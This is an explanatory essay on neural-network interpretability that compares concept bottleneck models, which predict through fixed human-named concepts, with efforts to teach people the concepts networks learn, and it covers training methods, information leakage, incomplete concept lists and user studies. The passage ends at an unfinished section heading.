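# Should learned features be constrained to human-named concepts, or should people learn the concepts networks form?

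## Two ways to make a network understandable

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its designers choose the examples and the training procedure but not the intermediate computations the network learns, and for large networks they mostly do not know what those computations are. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to identify these computations and describe them in a form people can use.

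Researchers disagree about how to make networks understandable. Some think engineers should build or train networks so that their inner workings match concepts people already have names for. Others would leave the network as training made it and try to teach people what it has learned. A small example can introduce the terms needed to describe both positions.

### A bird classifier from the inside

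A network that identifies bird species from photographs receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. The first layer turns that list into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns the new list into another, and so on until the last layer produces one score per species. The numbers in between are the network's activations. If a layer produces 500 of them, each photograph becomes a point in a 500-dimensional space, called that layer's activation space.

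A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that responds to some property of the input, often a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) for a photograph of a hawk and (−1, 0.5) for a photograph of a sparrow, and the feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 for the hawk and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 for the sparrow, so the feature is strongly active for the hawk and inactive for the sparrow. Researchers look at directions because a single neuron, which produces one activation, often responds to several things that people see as unrelated.

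Suppose the feature is high on thousands of photographs wherever the beak hooks downward, and pushing the activations along this direction changes which species the network outputs. Then there are decent grounds for calling it the network's version of "curved beak". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to make a causal difference. It also ties the word "feature" to concepts that people can interpret. A looser sense, which lets a feature respond to a property nobody has a word for, suits this disagreement better because the dispute is about what to do with such features.

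"Curved beak" is a concept, meaning a reusable unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one learner can pass to another. A birdwatcher can teach it to a child with a dozen pictures. This definition follows a talk by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), which said a concept should be useful, minimal and transferable. "Curved beak" is also a human-named concept, because people have a label for it.

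To find out whether the classifier's activations carry that concept, a researcher can train a probe, which is a second, much smaller classifier. The researcher collects photographs that people have labeled as showing a curved beak or not, runs them through the unaltered bird network, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the curved beaks and negative for the rest, and tests the probe on photographs not used in the fitting. If the probe does well on those, the concept is readable from that layer, and *w* is a candidate for the feature.

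It is only a candidate, because information can sit in the activations without affecting the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the probed property entirely. A second limitation matters more for what follows. A probe can find only concepts its maker already had, because somebody has to label the photographs first.

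The network's features need not match concepts that people have named. Training rewards the bird classifier only for identifying the right species. A direction that responded to some joint property of feather texture, posture and background blur would work as well as "curved beak" if it separated the species, even though people have no name for that property. Knowing which pixels mattered does not settle what such a feature responds to. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that marks a picture of a red sports car "positive". Highlighting the car's pixels does not show whether the classifier responded to its being a car, being red or being sporty, so we cannot tell how it would classify a red tractor.

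A network trained only for its task, with no constraint on its internal features, is a black-box model. Anyone with the file can read every number in the network, but doing so does not help much in understanding it. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, calculates that a person doing one operation per second would need hundreds of years to carry out a single pass through a language model with seven billion parameters.

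### Kim's two circles

Kim's diagram, which dates from a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows two overlapping circles. H contains the concepts people have, and M contains the concepts machines have. "Curved beak" belongs in the overlap if the bird classifier really uses it. H−M contains the concepts only people have, and M−H contains the concepts only machines have. Kim's usual example from M−H is move 37 in the second game that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players can explain the move at length in hindsight, but Kim says they still do not know how to generalize it.

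The circles are a simplification. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce the diagram in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, but they expect that even concepts that look shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. There is also no single set of human concepts, H, so matching human concepts always means matching those of particular people. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation to a doctor and meaningless to the patient. Kim introduces the circles with two people from different cultures, one of whom knows the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and that "love" does not capture.

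Researchers also disagree about what can go into the circles. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as something a human recognizes, a variable inside the model paired with a description a person can read. On that definition, M−H contains no concepts. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no natural human description. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and counts any property that some function of the machine defines, even "neuron 1383 fires". Kim's requirement that a concept be useful and teachable falls somewhere in between. It seems the most workable definition for comparing the two positions, because it lets experiments determine whether M−H contains anything worth learning.

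### Moving the machine, or moving the people

Those who favor constraint want to bring M into the overlap. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone. The best argument for it is that people can understand and correct the model's reasoning. If the bird classifier has to use "curved beak" and "yellow breast", a birdwatcher who has never heard of activation space can read why it answered "hawk", notice that it got the beak wrong, and correct that concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) names this kind of intervention as a key advantage of concept-based models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets out the requirements behind it. The person and the model must share a fixed vocabulary, each entry must mean the same thing for both, and the concepts must fully determine the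 output. If such a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and have trained language models along these lines, add that explanations made after training describe a system that was not trained to conform to them. They prefer to build the explanation into the computation from the start.

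Kim, Hewitt, Geirhos and Schut want to enlarge H. They argue that a machine that beats every human player presumably owes part of its strength to concepts the players lack, and that leaving its features alone preserves that strength. If people can learn some of those concepts, they gain knowledge as well as an explanation. Kim hopes for the equivalent of move 37 in medicine and science, and the abstract of the 2022 ICLR keynote *Beyond interpretability* describes the ultimate goal as a language that "will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". Kim also gives a safety reason for learning these concepts, which is that behavior that surprises a machine's makers is likely to come from M−H, so people who know only the overlap will be unprepared for it.

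The strength of this second case depends on how much M−H contains. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that M−H may have shrunk while machines were catching up with people, but predict that it will probably grow again as machines surpass people. However, a program can also win by applying familiar concepts faster, more consistently and further ahead than any person could, in which case there would be less to teach than its results suggest.

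Both camps argue from the failure of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Researchers tried for years to explain black-box models this way, but the maps proved unreliable. Kim, who had worked on such methods, concludes that the field went wrong by pretending that M equals H. Madsen and colleagues review much the same failures and conclude that the networks should have been trained differently. The failures alone support neither conclusion, because a tool that misdescribes unconstrained networks is not evidence about constrained networks or about what people can learn.

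An audience member at Kim's 2023 talk asked why one should not restrict M, the machine's concepts, instead of expanding H, the human ones. Kim explained instead why people should not try to learn all of M, which is too big and may include parts that present human intelligence cannot understand. This left the question unanswered and conceded part of the challenge, since some concepts will remain machine-only however much people are taught. Another questioner worried that people would reduce new concepts to simpler ones they find comfortable, as they do with p-values in statistics. Kim's only answer was to study people as closely as machines.

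### Naming is not teaching

People often confuse both approaches with a third, attaching existing names to features after training. Constraining features during training changes the network, and teaching people the network's concepts changes what they understand, but naming a feature afterward changes only its description.

Probes name features one concept at a time, while more recent tools produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation *h* from the original model into a written description. The second reconstructs *h* from the description alone, and training reduces the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is close to *h*, the description must carry much of the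 information in *h*. The descriptions read as ordinary English, but they sometimes include invented details. For example, when the input is about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the input never mentions.

A network's concepts can also have the wrong names even when its calculations are correct. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a hypothetical translation between two vocabularies in which "unum" means zero and "nulla" means one. The calculations still come out right, but anyone who trusts the words will misread every step. Researchers can find this swap with a probe and correct the labels, but subtler mismatches are harder to catch. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues object that such a label invites people to assume that the machine's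 concept of sentiment is the same as their own. They would give the machine's concept a newly coined word, as a reminder that people still have to work out what it means. They acknowledge that the new word only makes the concept easier to refer to and doesn't yet amount to understanding it.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes testing whether a person has learned a machine's concept by showing them new cases and measuring how accurately they predict the machine's output. For example, someone who has learned "superhuman chess concept 23" should be able to tell whether it applies to a board position they have never seen. Kim and Schut used a similar test in their work with chess grandmasters.

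Barez and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints, which fix a list of human concepts in advance, from structural constraints, which force a network to use few connections or separate modules. A structural constraint can make features easier to pick out, but it does not fix their meanings in advance, so people may still have to learn those meanings.

### What the understanding is for

Schut treats interpretability as a tool and does not give it a single definition for all uses, arguing that different goals call for different trade-offs. The choice between constraining features to human-named concepts and teaching people the network's concepts may well also depend on the goal.

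Human-named concepts are better suited to auditing a single decision. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant, the bank and a court all need to understand the reasons without first learning the model's own concepts. Human-named concepts are even more useful for correcting a decision, because a person can overrule a concept such as "curved beak" only if they know what it means and the model's answer depends on it.

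Scientific discovery favors having people learn the network's concepts. People can use a network confined to a fixed list of concepts to find new relations among them, but not to learn concepts missing from the list. Schut notes that discovery also requires less faithful explanations than auditing does. An explanation that departs somewhat from the model's internals may still be useful if it captures a real mechanism in the disease or game being studied, whereas someone checking a model for deception needs to know what the model actually computes.

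It is hardest to say which approach suits the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. This purpose is no longer remote. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work with a nearer payoff, including monitoring reasoning that models do not write out and tracing the causes of misbehavior. Barez and colleagues think that discovery-oriented methods may serve safety better than lists drawn up in advance, since the most concerning failures are the ones nobody has thought to list. Yet descriptions in ordinary English have already helped auditors. When an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated pointed to a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers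 were then able to trace the problem to faulty training data without having to learn a new concept. The descriptions do not capture everything, since the activations rebuilt from them account for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. An overseer cannot tell from that percentage whether the remainder is noise, a result of imperfect training of the tool, or content for which English has no words.

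## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through a fixed list of named concepts

When researchers describe a trained network in words, their description misses part of its activity. In principle, a concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it computes its answer only from its list of named concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and compared several ways of training it. Engineers had built similar models for recognizing faces and animals as early as 2009. Been Kim, one of the paper's seven authors, later argued for teaching people the concepts that unconstrained networks form.

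### Structure and training

The concept encoder, *g*, turns an input *x* into *k* numbers, one for each concept on the list. The label predictor, *f*, turns those numbers into an answer, so the whole model computes *f(g(x))*.

A toy bird classifier uses two concepts, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For a photograph of a hawk, *g* produces 0.1 for "curved beak" and 0.2 for "yellow breast". *f* scores "hawk" as 3 × beak − 2 × breast and "goldfinch" as −2 × beak + 4 × breast. Hawk gets 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and goldfinch gets −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the model predicts "goldfinch". A birdwatcher sees that the beak is curved and changes the 0.1 to 1. Hawk now gets 2.6 and goldfinch −1.2, so the prediction becomes "hawk". This intervention changes the prediction reliably because *f* has no other access to the photograph.

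Training requires examples that carry labels for the concepts as well as for the answer, and it uses two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The concept loss *L_C* adds up the differences between *g(x)* and the labeled concepts. The task loss *L_Y* is the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

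- **Independent training.** *g* learns to minimize *L_C*. Separately, *f* learns to minimize *L_Y* from the labeled concepts, and engineers connect the two parts only afterward.
- **Sequential training.** *g* learns first, in the same way, and *f* then learns from *g*'s estimates instead of the labels.
- **Joint training.** Both parts learn together by minimizing *L_Y* + λ*L_C*, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

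An independently trained *f* has been trained only on correct concept values, so it receives *g*'s mistakes only when the model is in use. Under sequential training, *f* can adapt to them. If *g* often misses curved beaks in photographs taken from the front, *f* can learn to give beaks less weight. Joint training also lets *g* change its "curved beak" score whenever doing so improves the final answer. This helps accuracy but allows leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. As λ approaches zero, a joint model becomes a black-box model with concept names attached to arbitrary numbers.

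### Birds and knees

The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. Because the annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were marked as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The medical task used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model graded the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten clinical findings as concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

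| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade (root mean square) | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the constraint did not hurt performance, and two of the bottleneck models did slightly better than the black-box model. The sequential model also matched the black-box model with only about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, every bottleneck model did worse than the black-box model. The joint model came closest, but its λ was only 0.01, so it was also the freest to adjust its concepts to suit the task.

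A plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks is that radiologists use these same findings to assign the arthritis grade, so the list nearly defines the answer. No such rule guarantees that 112 attributes are enough to separate 200 bird species.

A calculation in the same paper points the same way. Suppose the concepts are a noisy linear function of a *d*-dimensional input, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the *k* concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With plenty of data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary regression from input to answer, is at most

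((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and four times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, the ratio is (0.04 + 1)/5, or about 0.21. A short list of cleanly labeled concepts can therefore make learning much easier. But the derivation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which is exactly what a critic of the constraint would dispute.

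Bottleneck models were also more accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes so that each species had its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The black-box model's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that bottleneck models might not have the same advantage with another list of concepts or another kind of shift between training and test data.

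The experiments also tested whether a black-box model learns the same concepts without being trained on them. Linear probes on the black-box bird model got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee data, the probes' typical error in a finding was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Training a model on a known set of concepts therefore helps it represent them accurately.

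### What a correction is worth

Koh and colleagues simulated expert interventions by replacing the model's estimates with the dataset's labels, rather than having radiologists make the corrections. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, they corrected related attributes together, such as all those about wing color, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

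The training method affected how well corrections worked. With all ten knee findings corrected, the independent model did best because its *f* had learned from correct values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other bottleneck models. Giving the true findings to a joint knee model with a very small λ slightly increased its error. Its concept scores no longer matched the named findings, so the true values were misleading input for *f*. Good task accuracy does not guarantee that corrections work, so anyone who plans to rely on them should test them directly.

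The bird results are optimistic, as the paper acknowledges. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and every bird of a species is labeled with the same attributes. A correction therefore supplies the value typical of the species, which may give the model more information about the right answer than an attribute labeled from the photograph would. However, the researchers restricted corrections to visible parts of the bird.

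An intervention also does not show whether a concept causes the outcome in the world. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, correcting the model's estimate of swelling can improve its grade even if swelling does not cause the disease.

### Concept lists from language models

The main practical obstacle was that people had to choose the concepts and then label them in thousands of training examples. Later designs use other models for both tasks.

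In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, and anything too close to a class name, since citing "hawk" would not explain a prediction of "hawk". They labeled the images using CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The dot product of an image's vector and the vector for "hooked beak" indicates how well the phrase fits the image. They trained *g* to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's across the training images, and dropped any concept that *g* could not track well enough.

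This made much longer lists possible. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the model used 4,505 concepts. It classified 71.95% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the black-box network it started from. Part of the loss came from the researchers allowing only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per category in *f*, to keep explanations readable. The same restriction on the original network's final layer lowered that network's accuracy to 74.35%.

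Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class and broke them into short phrases. A selection procedure then favored phrases that fit few classes and together covered many aspects of a class's appearance. With all the training data, the bottleneck averaged 85.72% over eleven datasets, against 87.38% for a classifier working directly from CLIP's image vectors. With one training image per class, the bottleneck scored 63.35% and the classifier 51.69%. The written descriptions supply knowledge that one photograph cannot, but the bottleneck's advantage disappeared once there were four images per class.

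These models need no human annotation, but there is less assurance that a concept matches its name. GPT-3 generates the phrase, and CLIP's scores determine what it means in practice, which may not be what a birdwatcher means by it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared such automatic labels with expert annotations where both were available. The automatic labels produced less accurate concepts and, on some datasets, more leakage. The paper concludes that the resulting models tend to be less interpretable than bottlenecks trained on expert labels.

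### Where accuracy stands

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy figures for many of these models provide little information about their concepts. In a typical design, *g* multiplies an image's features *h* by a matrix *W_c*, and *f* multiplies the result by a matrix *W_f*. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so *W_f W_c h* is an ordinary linear classifier of *h*. If the list has at least as many concepts as *h* has dimensions, then for almost any *W_c*, a suitable *W_f* can reproduce any linear classifier of *h*, whatever the concepts are named.

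The experiment confirmed this. On 100 ImageNet categories, linear bottlenecks scored above 85% when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, and they did equally well with vocabulary from Roman law. Oikarinen and colleagues' model uses sparse weights, which restrict *W_f*, but Tapli and colleagues still count it among those affected.

They fix this by putting a nonlinear step inside *g*, which prevents the two matrices from merging. Accuracy then fell by roughly 25 points when they replaced the relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. The drop is reassuring, but a model that loses only 25 points still gets a good deal of information through the irrelevant concepts.

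With this repair, and with extra training to imitate an unconstrained classifier, the remaining accuracy gap depends heavily on the network that supplies the image features. With ResNet-50, an older image network, the bottleneck reached 85.47% on the 100 categories, against 91.30% for an unconstrained linear classifier on the same features. On photographs of 365 kinds of places, it reached 35.44% against 47.33%. With a recent network called Perception Encoder and a better model to score the concepts, the bottleneck reached 96.14% on the 100 categories, against 96.56%. The gap therefore ranged from less than half a point on the easier task with the recent network to about twelve points on the harder task with ResNet-50. Tapli and colleagues add that their imitation-trained models still need checking for leakage, so even the small gap may understate the accuracy lost by relying on named concepts.

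### AnyBottle: features first, names last

The design in *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to removing the gap, by reversing the usual order of work. It starts with a sparse autoencoder instead of a list of concepts written by people or language models. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the image experiments, the dictionary held 8,192 unnamed features.

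A black-box classifier, the teacher, guides the choice among them. In each round, the procedure predicts the teacher's outputs as well as it can from the features chosen so far. It then takes the images with the largest remaining errors and finds the regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Features active in those regions become candidates, and the one that best accounts for the remaining error is added to the list. On a dataset that included chainsaws, for example, one round added a feature that responds to toothed chains. The procedure stops when the bottleneck's predictions are close enough to the teacher's or no longer improve.

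The final predictor trains on randomly shortened versions of the list, so it can also predict from only the first few features. It needed two features to classify one photograph of a gorilla confidently and fourteen for one of a polar bear.

The bottleneck's accuracy was within about two points of its teacher's on six image datasets. It was 0.3 points ahead on ten everyday categories and on fifteen kinds of machine, and 1.1 points ahead on 102 kinds of flower. It was 0.3 points behind on a mixture of animals and machines, 1.8 behind on dog breeds and 2.2 behind on skin lesions. It used 34 features for the everyday categories and 447 for the skin lesions. Results were similar on two text datasets when the teacher was a trained classifier.

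In the last step, an automated agent called MAIA proposed a description for each selected feature. MAIA can test a guess by generating or editing images, for instance to check whether a feature follows color or shape. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the names, but nobody did so in their experiments, and they list verification as future work. They did measure whether the images that activate a feature most strongly resemble one another, and AnyBottle generally did well on this. But a consistent feature can still have the wrong name or respond to something for which English has no good phrase, and MAIA will presumably produce a description in either case.

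AnyBottle is therefore weaker evidence for constraining networks to human concepts than its accuracy suggests. It shows that a few dozen or a few hundred features can carry nearly everything a black-box classifier uses, but not that people already had these concepts. It also selects features for agreement with the teacher, so the bottleneck will copy any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on. The short list should at least make such a shortcut easier for a reviewer to notice.

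### How many concepts people can use

A model with 4,505 named concepts may be no easier to follow than a black-box model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 participants online to test how many concepts people can handle. Each participant looked at photographs of scenes and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. The screen showed scores for four possible answers, calculated from these marks, and the participant then guessed which answer the model had given.

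Longer lists of concepts made people slower and less thorough. The median time per photograph rose from 17 seconds with 8 concepts to 28 with 16 and 46 with 32. At those list lengths, people recognized 71.7%, 61.0% and 56.8% of the concepts that were present. The concepts they marked indicated the model's answer about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. A comparison group that saw only example images for each answer identified the model's answer 60% of the time and worked faster. Most participants (82%) said they preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32.

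The study tested explanations that approximated an ordinary scene classifier with a weighted sum of concepts, not a trained bottleneck model. Most bottleneck models use the same form of explanation, so the limit on attention should apply to them too. It probably applies to the concepts a person must check for one decision rather than to the model's whole list. If so, the label-free models, with 25 to 35 weights per category, are right at the limit, and AnyBottle has an advantage because it stops early on easy images. People who debug models professionally might tolerate longer lists than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

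### Whether the concepts improve decisions

Most research on concept bottleneck models has evaluated the models alone, and the few studies of people using them had as few as 13 participants per group. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with 705 participants after exclusions. Each model used only six concepts, to limit the load on participants.

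One experiment asked people to decide whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other asked them to tell two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest or a white throat. Each participant judged ten items under one of four conditions: no support, the model's predicted label, the label with the six concepts, or the label with concepts that the participant could edit to see how the prediction changed. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

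| Support | Emails: correct decisions | Sparrows: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no support in both experiments. The comparison that matters for bottlenecks is with the label alone, and those differences, of two to four points, were not statistically significant. People also added little to the model's accuracy. The model alone was right on 80% of these items, and the best groups reached 83%.

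Emails that the model misclassified were an encouraging exception. On these, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Seeing the concepts apparently helped some of them reject a wrong label.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (36% in the email experiment and 35% in the sparrow experiment). The rest mostly used the feature sensibly. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. Excluding the nonusers raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which was significantly above the label-only group, though only just (*p* = .049), but it made no difference for the emails.

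The 86% figure calls for caution because it covers only people who chose to change concepts. They may simply be more careful, and no similar test could remove careless people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, since it should have raised the email result as well. This is a partial answer at best, because careful looking may well help more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails, which people judge every day.

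The sparrow experiment also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks, and the failures were concentrated in the group without support. The researchers then assigned later recruits to whichever groups were short of people, but the results held among the first 400, whom they had assigned at random. If the exclusions left the group without support unusually attentive, they would have made the benefit of support look smaller.

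Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and interact with the model. Koh and colleagues, in the original case for interventions, similarly thought them most useful where a person can judge the color of a wing but not the species. However, the two experiments cannot separate these conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar than the email task and based on more visible concepts. In both experiments, people who changed concepts were also less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen it misidentify things that were obvious to them.

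Six concepts were enough because both tasks had only two possible answers. A model that has to distinguish 200 species will usually need a longer list, and shortening that list so people can check it increases the risk of leaving out a concept the task requires.

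## What happens when the list of concepts is incomplete

Concept incompleteness means that the listed concepts lack some of the information the task needs, which limits how accurate a concept bottleneck model can be. Suppose the list has two yes-or-no concepts, "curved beak" and "yellow breast", and the model has to tell five equally common species apart. A goldfinch has only the yellow breast, a sparrow has neither, and a certain parrot has both. A hawk and a falcon both have a curved beak and no yellow breast, so the model cannot tell them apart and is right at most 80% of the time, even if it judges every beak and breast perfectly.

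Most bottleneck models can get around this limit because they pass graded scores to the label predictor instead of yes-or-no values. Suppose the concept encoder gives hawks 0.9 for "curved beak" and falcons 0.7. Both scores are above 0.5, so anyone checking the concepts sees both marked as having curved beaks, which is correct. The label predictor can use a threshold of 0.8 to tell them apart and identify all five species correctly. Concept accuracy and species accuracy are then both 100%, but the beak score also encodes a difference between hawks and falcons that "curved beak" does not describe.

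A birdwatcher looks at a falcon, correctly notes that its beak is curved, and sets the score to 1. The score is now above 0.8, so the answer changes from "falcon" to "hawk".

Graded scores are sometimes accurate. If falcons have less strongly curved beaks than hawks, a score of 0.7 may accurately describe the beak, but it may also come from the shape of the wings. The score is the same in both cases, which makes leakage hard to judge in real models.

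### Putting numbers on the gap and the leak

The usual definitions rely on mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount, in bits, by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, and a vertical bar introduces what one already knows. Let X be the photograph, Y the species and C the true values of the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats a list as complete when

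I(Y;X | C) ≈ 0.

If the list of concepts is complete, someone who knows the true value of each one learns nothing more about the species from the photograph. In the five-species example, the photograph still shows whether the bird is a hawk or a falcon. Telling the two apart takes one bit and is necessary for two birds in five, so the gap is 0.4 bits. Identifying one of five equally common species takes 2.32 bits, of which the two concepts supply 1.92.

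Leakage compares the model's score for a concept, Ĉᵢ, with the concept's true value, Cᵢ. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

meaning that the score reveals more about the answer than the true value would. Inter-concept leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ),

meaning that the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value would. The falcon's 0.7 does both. It identifies the species, and it thereby also reveals that the breast is not yellow.

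Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turn these inequalities into scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For task leakage, they divide the extra information by the total uncertainty about the answer, count negative values as zero, and average over the concepts. In the example, the true beak value carries 0.97 bits about the species. If parrots get the same beak score as hawks, the graded score carries 1.52 bits, so the leakage for that concept is (1.52 − 0.97)/2.32, or about 0.24.

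A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure: how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. In the five-species example, the difference is 20 points. For real photographs, nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so researchers have to estimate it.

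Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of leakage does harm. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts task leakage as a remedy for an incomplete list if designers control it well, but says leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues usually find task leakage more serious. They add that leakage between concepts may help a model recover when it predicts one concept badly, since the same information is available elsewhere.

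### Leakage without any incentive to leak

Joint training rewards leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without that reward. They trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. They also used sequential training, so the concept encoder learned nothing about the task. The label predictor was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

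The scores were informative because each one depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even two irrelevant scores preserve some of the differences among the other digits.

A second experiment left out a concept on purpose. The answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two labeled concepts reached 0.875, the maximum possible from those two concepts, because they give no basis for ranking a quarter of such pairs. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

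Concept accuracy does not reveal any of this. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that identified simple three-dimensional shapes and differed in how heavily training weighted the concepts. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below a predictor trained on those values.

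Their medical example shows how an incomplete list could cause harm. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If training pushes information about the spread into the tumor-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may also erase that information.

The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, independently trained models with rounded concepts had leakage scores near zero. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and found that graded concepts leaked more than rounded ones, but that rounded bottlenecks were often less accurate and harder to train. Rounding also may not stop every leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a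 modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the images than expected.

Bottlenecks whose concepts come from language models have the same problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested the label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues by shuffling the concept scores among the training images to break the link between each image and its concepts. The design leaked strongly because its label predictor uses class information in the continuous scores.

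### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

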